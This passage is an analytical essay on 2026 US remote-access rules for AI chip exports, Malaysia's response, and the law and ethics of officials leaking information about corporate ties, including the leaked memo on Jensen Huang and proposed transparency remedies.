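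But the government had been working on the problem for months, and nobody could have written 132 pages of export regulations in a week. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported in March that Commerce had pulled a much broader draft, which an official described as preliminary. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that the administration was working on a narrower one. According to Tom's Hardware, it was aimed at remote access through Thailand and Singapore, both of which are on the final list.

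The leak probably affected the timing of the rule's release. Tom's Hardware attributes the withdrawal of the March draft to pressure from the American AI industry, and the August draft could have been withdrawn too. By about 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. The government then released it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The administration was trying to keep a fragile trade truce with China, so it is unlikely to have chosen that day without some pressure at home, unless it wanted the rule as a bargaining chip.

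The leak may also have made the rule stricter. The August reports mention only two of the five countries, and neither is Malaysia, where Megaspeed's chips were. However, the full August draft isn't public, and BIS could have added the other three in September or October for unrelated reasons.

The Megaspeed inquiry and Rubio's memo both came before the August draft, and may have influenced it before the leak made Rubio's warning public. The best guess is that concern about cases like Megaspeed led to the rule, and that the leak then made delaying or dropping it too embarrassing.

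### Malaysia, industry and Congress

Malaysia has a lot to lose. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in its data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply, but wanted to know how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements.

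By December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating. He accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Accepting the rule for American companies concedes very little because they, unlike the other investors, don't need a licence for Malaysia. Anwar can't exempt the other investors, since the legal duty falls on whoever exports the chips. But American officials would find it much harder to check data centres in Malaysia without his government's help.

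The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the controls. The request is fair, since BIS has warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, and a government can hardly stop buyers it can't identify. Washington should soon have much of this list from exporters' reports and licence applications, but it would have to decide to share information that it normally keeps confidential.

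Companies have mostly asked for clarity. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls for guidance and support for businesses that need licences. Morrison Foerster advises its readers to consider commenting, directly or through trade associations, on the threshold and on how operators should add up computing power across sites. A higher threshold or a narrower definition of "linked" would let Chinese customers rent more computing power without changing the rule's stated purpose, so these technical comments deserve as much attention as any request for a new exemption. By early December, there was no public sign that BIS had amended the rule.

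The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access itself, and so could cover Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences for China and requiring Commerce to track where chips go. The new rule makes Lawler's bill look less urgent, but a statute would last longer and put BIS on firmer legal ground if a data-centre company sued. A new administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, also an interim final rule, within four months.

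## When an official may disclose corporate ties

Much of what the public knows about the Megaspeed inquiry and Rubio's memo comes from officials who had no permission to discuss them. Some may have wanted to expose misconduct, while others may have wanted to win the argument over chip exports. American and European law protects officials who report wrongdoing, but it gives much less protection to those who publish companies' confidential files or classified intelligence. Chip licensing depends heavily on both kinds of material.

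### What American law protects

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids federal agencies to punish employees for disclosing information that they reasonably believe shows a breach of a law or regulation, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, an abuse of authority, or a specific and major threat to public health or safety. Employees are protected even if their reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. They can go straight to a newspaper, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for the sake of defence or foreign policy.

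Those two exceptions don't apply to reports made inside the government. Under *Section 2302 prohibited personnel practices*, an employee can also report to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, or to the Special Counsel, who runs an independent office for whistleblowers.

An official who secretly owns Nvidia shares and works on Nvidia's licences is probably breaking Section 208, so a colleague who discloses this has a good claim to protection. But many of the controversial ties were legal. Sacks had ethics waivers, and Section 208 doesn't cover the interests of Lutnick's adult sons. An employee who revealed non-public details of a legal tie would have to show an abuse of authority or one of the other listed harms, and might well fail.

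The main Supreme Court case on the first exception concerned an air marshal, a guard who travels on passenger flights. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, Chief Justice Roberts (2015) recounts that in July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed Robert MacLean and other marshals on a hijacking plot. A few days later, the TSA cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. A supervisor told MacLean that the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress protested, and within 24 hours the TSA put marshals back on the flights. It fired MacLean in 2006 because its regulations prohibited the disclosure.

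The court ruled 7–2 for MacLean. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" in one part of the sentence and only "law" in the exception, so a regulation couldn't remove the protection. Roberts reasoned that otherwise an agency could escape the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The statute behind the TSA's regulations didn't prohibit the disclosure either, since it only let the agency decide what to keep secret.

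BIS therefore can't silence its staff with an internal confidentiality rule, but Congress can, and it has passed two relevant laws. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information without legal authority. It covers a company's operations and sources of income as well as its trade secrets, and the penalty is up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The export control statute separately keeps licence applications from the public.

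The appeals court in MacLean's case held that a statute is specific enough if it leaves no discretion, sets particular criteria for secrecy or names particular types of information. Both of these laws name types of information. An official who gave a reporter a licence file would probably lose the Whistleblower Protection Act's protection and might face prosecution.

Disclosing to Congress is safer. Under the export control statute, the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can ask the Commerce Department for licence files. An official who suspects something is wrong can tell the committee which files to request.

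Reporting to the inspector general is safer still. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General Act of 1978* (2021) lets inspectors general investigate employees' complaints and generally forbids them to reveal an employee's name without consent. The Special Counsel can require an agency's head to investigate a credible report, but this is awkward when the report is about the agency's own leaders. A complaint about Jeffrey Kessler's handling of the Megaspeed case would have gone to Lutnick, his superior.

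### The narrower channels for classified material

*House Report 115-342* describes a dual system that Congress set up in 1978. The system broadly protects disclosures of unclassified information and has a shorter list of permitted recipients for the rest. Intelligence employees have a further procedure for an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress. They report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

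This procedure doesn't cover differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst can't use it to report that selling H200s to China is foolish, but perhaps can use it to report that officials hid a spying risk from Congress. According to the summary in *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, courts can't review what the inspector general or the agency does with a report.

The Special Counsel can also receive classified reports, but must send any that contain secret foreign intelligence to the intelligence committees and the president's national security adviser. Rubio holds that post, so he would have received any such report that he had exaggerated the case against Alice Huang.

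Giving classified information to a newspaper has no such protection and can be a crime under the Espionage Act. Many of the people who could have read the memo had little protection anyway, because the Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover appointees in policymaking jobs.

### European officials

Under Article 22a of the EU Staff Regulations, an official of the EU institutions who learns of possible fraud, corruption or a serious breach of duty must tell a superior or OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office. If that doesn't resolve the matter within the period the institution has set, the official may go to the European Parliament, the Council, the Court of Auditors or the Ombudsman, among others, under Article 22b. The official must honestly and reasonably believe that the information is substantially true.

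The list does not include journalists. Article 17 forbids officials from disclosing what they learn at work, even after they leave, unless it is already public.

National officials have more freedom than Commission officials, because the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers them. They can go public if they have reported a breach of EU law to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. They can go public at once if the danger is imminent or they have reason to think the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act. An official at a French regulator may therefore be able to tell a newspaper about an AI company's breach when a Commission official who knows the same facts could not. It's hard to see a good reason for the difference, since the Commission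 has the main powers over the largest models.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect companies' confidential information, including source code. It makes an exception for the cases listed in EU trade-secrets law, which include revealing misconduct to protect the public interest. This is more sensible than the American position, where an official has to work out whether evidence of wrongdoing also counts as confidential business information. But the exception doesn't release Commission staff from Article 17 of the Staff Regulations, so it probably helps them less than it appears to.

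### Conditions for a justified leak

The philosopher Sissela Bok gave an early account of the ethics of whistleblowing in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980). In her view, whistleblowers dissent from a decision, break a loyalty to their colleagues and accuse particular people. They should therefore check their facts, and they should try other routes before going public unless there is no time or the people they would report to are involved. They also owe fairness to the accused, which she says includes asking whether the public has any right to the information. People may be curious about an official's unusual sex life, for example, even though it is not a matter of public interest. Bok prefers that accusers give their names, because an anonymous charge is harder to check or answer.

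In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar sets stricter conditions for disclosing state secrets. A disclosure should expose an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and reveal as little as possible. The official should also be willing to come forward so that the public can judge the motive.

Sagar doubts that many officials will identify themselves when they disclose, because the government can ruin those who do. Most leak anonymously instead, so voters end up relying on people they can't question or remove. Editors filter the leaks, but voters can't remove editors either. Sagar still doesn't want to eliminate leaking, because Congress and the courts often know only what the executive tells them.

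Candice Delmas allows more disclosure. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), she calls unauthorised disclosure of state secrets a kind of "political vigilantism", since the leaker takes over a decision that belongs to someone else. She thinks this is normally wrong but can be justified if the leaker acts with restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and debate, even if it doesn't show that anyone broke the law. In her book *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that disobedience can be justified even if the people involved act in secret and try to avoid punishment.

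This disagreement matters for corporate ties because many of them are legal. If Sagar is right that a leak should expose an abuse, nobody should leak the details of a valid ethics waiver. Delmas's view fits conflicts of interest better, since a legal stake can influence a decision as much as an illegal one. But "what the public ought to know" can justify almost anything a leaker wants to publish. A reasonable limit would be to allow a leak only when the official with the tie is currently making decisions about the company and the public can't find out about the tie any other way.

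In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen explains why governments put up with so much leaking. He notes that the US government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the press, although presidents had complained about leaks for decades. His main explanation is that senior officials leak too. They give reporters secret information to test a policy, send a signal abroad or win a fight with another department. Pozen calls these authorised disclosures "plants". A plant works only if readers think it might be a real leak. If the government punished every real leak, everyone would know that any secret in the newspaper had official approval.

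Pozen adds that many disclosures are neither clearly approved nor clearly forbidden. When a newspaper cites "people briefed on the matter", readers usually can't tell whether the source is a junior official risking prison or a cabinet secretary's spokesperson.

Recent leak inquiries fit parts of this theory. In July 2026, after reports on security problems with a plane that Qatar had given Trump, the White House chief of staff and the FBI director personally helped run the search for the leakers. Holmes, Lybrand and Rabinowitz report in *Officials asked to turn over phones at the White House* that investigators asked some officials for their phones and that the Justice Department subpoenaed four *New York Times* journalists. Semafor reported that the FBI was also investigating Joe Kent, a senior counterterrorism official who had resigned in protest over the war in Iran, for allegedly sharing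 classified information. That inquiry began before Kent resigned, so his resignation can't have caused it.

No comparable search over the Huang memo was visible by early December. Pozen's theory would easily explain this if a powerful official had approved the leak. The FBI could also have been working quietly, or the White House might not have wanted to draw more attention to a memo that embarrassed Trump.

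### The case against leaking

Jensen Huang resigned within days of the reports about the memo, before anyone had tested its claims. Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that the Justice Department had never formally investigated Huang, and that its inquiries into two Nvidia customers had found no evidence that he worked for China or knowingly passed technology to it. Unlike a defendant in court, who can see the evidence and answer it, Huang had to respond to newspaper accounts of a document he presumably couldn't read. He later told senators under oath that he had "never provided sensitive or confidential information to Alice Huang", according to the hearing transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026).

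Alice Huang has even fewer ways to defend herself. Reuters could neither reach her nor confirm that she had links to Chinese intelligence. CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) reports a separate inquiry into whether she broke the law on foreign agents, but an inquiry does not mean she has been charged. If the suspicion is wrong, newspapers around the world have falsely called her a spy.

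The administration's reply didn't follow fair process either. In *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*, Gooding (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche calling speculation about Huang "certainly not fair to him." Yet Trump had told Nvidia's board that Huang was cleared of wrongdoing when no one had formally investigated him and the related cases were still open.

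Leakers also choose which facts to release. *Rubio Rewrote Intelligence About Jensen Huang’s Affair* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* source who said that Rubio had recast the CIA's report "in his own more assertive terms". According to Raw Story's *Insiders say Rubio 'cooked the books' on spy story* (2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein went further, citing anonymous sources to report that American intelligence had never concluded that Alice Huang was a spy, which would contradict the *Times*. When Huang got his job back, *Trump’s New Nvidia Spin Instantly Wrecked by Damning Leaks* (Sargent, 2026) described new leaks suggesting that intelligence officials were still deeply concerned about him. Reuters' sources said almost the opposite. Each side can quote anonymous officials, whose claims readers can't check.

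An official release can also be selective. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) covered the departments' joint statement on Megaspeed, which named its authors but left out the reported restrictions on BIS staff. A statement with named authors is still easier to challenge, because Congress can call them to explain it.

Leaks may also lead companies to tell the government less. An exporter has to describe its customers to get a licence, so it will keep doing so even if some files leak. Leaks are more likely to discourage voluntary cooperation. Nvidia gave investigators documents and interviews in the cases against its customers, and AI developers give the Commerce Department early access to their models by agreement. A company that expects its test results to be leaked to the press can withdraw from such an agreement. An official therefore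 needs a better reason to leak information that a company volunteered than information the law required it to report.

Supporters of chip exports see the memo leak as plain politics. David Sacks said that people hostile to Huang "broke the law" to take him down, and Muse (2026) quotes him with approval in *Why Did the Intel Community Leak the Dubious Jensen Huang Spy Story*. Muse argues that officials had no right to choose the president's advisers for him and could instead have written a memo, briefed their superiors, resigned in protest or asked Congress for a ban.

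This is a serious objection, but officials had already used the first two options. Rubio had sent the memo to senior colleagues and, according to the *Times*, had warned Trump in person. An official who resigned couldn't have explained why, since the reason was classified. Muse is right that voters choose the president and the president chooses advisers, but voters can't judge that choice if they don't know about the risk. A leaker's bad motive doesn't make the information false, although it is a reason to check what the leaker left out.

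### Why leakers are hard to find

Some recent evidence supports Sagar's worry about accountability. In May 2026 the *Investigative Summary* (2026) from the Office of Inspector General at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer and competition regulator, described a two-year search for leakers at the agency. The search began with one internal memo that had reached a media outlet and grew to cover 23 possible leaks. Investigators searched email across the agency, interviewed staff, analysed metadata and sometimes issued subpoenas, but they didn't identify any leakers.

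Some of the information could only have come from inside the FTC, but some was so general, or so close to public material, that the investigators couldn't tell whether anyone had leaked it. They noticed that some leaks may have coincided with changes of leadership or public policy debates, which suggests that at least some leakers wanted to influence decisions. The inspector general had received no substantiated reports of leaks since mid-September 2025. The investigation may have frightened the leakers, or they may have left the agency.

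A leaker could easily avoid the inspector general's questions by leaving their job, because the inspector general can compel current employees to testify but not former ones. One senior official who had left declined an interview, though that isn't evidence of guilt.

MacLean was easier to catch. The TSA found out about him only because he later criticised its dress code on television in disguise, and colleagues recognised his voice. He then admitted to the earlier disclosure. Sagar's conditions include a willingness to come forward, but MacLean lost his job for years because he did so, while the FTC's leakers stayed anonymous and went unpunished. As long as that is the usual pattern, asking officials to give their names will mostly discourage the honest ones.

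### Four cases

An official may legally tell a reporter to look at a colleague's public financial disclosure, such as one that lists Nvidia shares, because senior officials file these forms for the public to read. The tip can still be unfair. The forms give values in ranges, such as $15,001 to $50,000, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the colleague's shares exceed the $25,000 limit for work on a rule. The colleague may also have sold the shares or withdrawn from the decision since filing. The official should ask the ethics office first, or at least tell the reporter what the form leaves out. If the official adds which licences the colleague is reviewing, the tip includes nonpublic information.

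Suppose the official learns that a colleague who reviews Nvidia's applications has hidden $40,000 of Nvidia shares in a spouse's account, and reports it to the inspector general. The report meets every condition because it alleges a crime, goes only to someone who can check it, exposes no secrets to the public and lets the colleague respond. The law protects the official even if the allegation is wrong, as long as the official reasonably believed it.

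If the inspector general does nothing, the official could tell a newspaper about the shares and probably keep the Act's protection, because no statute makes a colleague's share ownership secret in itself. But the official shouldn't hand over the colleague's confidential disclosure form, because a separate statute forbids making it public. MacLean's disclosure, which followed two failed attempts to raise the problem inside the government, is a good model.

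Leaking a firm's licence application is much harder to defend. If the official only thinks BIS was wrong to approve the sale, that is a policy disagreement, and the leak exposes the firm's customers and prices to competitors. If the file contains evidence of a false certificate or a corrupt approval, an inspector general or a congressional committee can read the whole file without publishing it. If both had ignored clear evidence, the official might be justified in revealing that the certificate was false, but not in leaking the file. Revealing this would probably still be a crime.

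Leaking a classified memo about a chief executive carries the highest legal risk. Unlike in the other cases, the person accused isn't an official and has no public power to abuse. The memo would have to reveal something about the government's own conduct to meet Sagar's first condition. Even then, the leaker would have to consider whether publication might expose an informant or a method of surveillance, which is hard to judge from one document.

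### The memo on Huang

Rubio's memo revealed something about the government's conduct only in combination with other facts. The affair by itself is close to Bok's example of information that interests the public without being its business. It became a public matter because Huang was lobbying the president over sales to China, the Commerce Department was approving those sales, and senior officials had been warned that he was close to a suspected spy. A narrow disclosure could have said that the government had such a warning about an exporter and kept approving its licences. The reports revealed this, but they also exposed the affair and the suspected spy's name.

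As far as anyone can tell, the evidence falls short of Sagar's standard. Political Wire quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that the memo's contents leaked, so reporters may have heard a description of the memo without seeing it. In that case, the public got the sources' account of Rubio's account of the CIA's report, and each retelling may have made the claims sound more certain. Officials do seem to have had some real evidence, including the surveillance that Curi and Caputo reported.

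It is unclear whether the leak was a last resort. The warning had reached the president and apparently Lutnick, and the approvals continued. The obvious next step was to tell the intelligence committees, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone had. Officials could also have warned Huang himself. Reuters reports that the FBI gave Nvidia's leaders at least two briefings on Chinese espionage, but doesn't say whether these were about Alice Huang or whether he attended.

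The leak was useful because it led to sworn testimony from Nvidia's two most important witnesses, most of which Congress might not have heard otherwise. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed systems with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He also said that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily.

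On the public evidence, the leak of the memo's accusation fails Sagar's conditions. It is doubtful even on Delmas's more generous view, because it revealed so much about two private people. The disclosures about the Megaspeed inquiry are easier to defend. They concerned how officials used their powers, and the claim that Kessler restricted his staff after a call from Nvidia's lawyer doesn't depend on intelligence about anyone's private life.

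Several unknown facts could change this judgement. If the intelligence committees had received the memo and done nothing, the leaker could more plausibly claim to have run out of other options. If publication lost the United States a valuable source in Chinese intelligence, the leak was worse than it looks. And if Rubio or his staff approved the leak, it was a plant in Pozen's sense, and no whistleblower took the risk that makes people sympathetic to leakers. Klippenstein accused Rubio of giving the story to the press and said Rubio had repeatedly declined to answer questions about it. That isn't proof, because an official whose memo leaked could have many reasons to refuse comment.

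### What governments could publish instead

Officials would have fewer reasons to leak if the public could learn more by legal means. Four remedies would help in different ways.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | Main weakness | Use in the Nvidia affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ethics waivers | Officials' remaining stakes and the reasons for allowing them | Only covers financial interests, and not the president's | None |
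| Meeting logs | Which companies contacted an official, when and why | Officials can leave out informal contacts | Would have shown the call from Nvidia's lawyer to Kessler |
| Published licence decisions | Which exporters got approval, for which chips and countries | Exposes some business and intelligence secrets | Would have shown the pattern of H200 approvals |
| Independent inspectors | Findings based on the full record, including secret files | Slow, and the president can dismiss them | Could have examined the restrictions and the memo |

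Publishing waivers takes the least work of these, because the agency has already written them. It could remove personal details and post each waiver before the official starts work. This would have let critics question Sacks's AI waiver three months earlier.

Meeting logs already work elsewhere. Since January 2025, all European Commission managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. For many pending decisions, the US Federal Communications Commission requires companies that lobby it privately to file a summary, usually within two business days. BIS could adopt a similar rule for export regulations and licences. Immediately publishing contacts about a criminal or smuggling investigation might warn a suspect, so officials should record them in the case file at once and the agency should publish them when the case ends. Yildirim says Teter's call took place more than a year before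 it became public. Its disclosure should not have required a leak.

The public would learn most from licence decisions, but these are the hardest to publish. Britain publishes quarterly figures on the export licences it grants and refuses, by destination and type of goods, without naming the exporters. Omitting names would hide little in chip exports, since readers could guess which company sold the H200s. The United States could publish the exporter, chip model, country and approximate quantity within three months of each approval, and withhold the buyer's name for longer. It should publish refusals only as totals, because a refusal can damage a company that did nothing wrong. A 2025 law already requires the Commerce Department to give Congress yearly details of applications involving certain restricted foreign companies, including the buyer, the value and the decision. The law doesn't cover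 most ordinary buyers, and the details stay confidential, but it shows that the department can compile such a list.

Some facts will always be too sensitive to publish, and those need an inspector who can read everything. American inspectors general have that access but not enough independence. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. An official deciding whether to report a conflict of interest to an inspector will reasonably consider whether that inspector might soon be dismissed.

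Congress could let presidents remove inspectors general only for misconduct or neglect, though the Supreme Court might strike down such a law. It could more easily let inspectors general compel testimony from former officials, such as someone who had moved from BIS to a chip company. But the FTC's inspector general could have used that power to search for leakers, so Congress should limit it to suspected misconduct and bar inspectors general from using it to identify people who disclosed wrongdoing.
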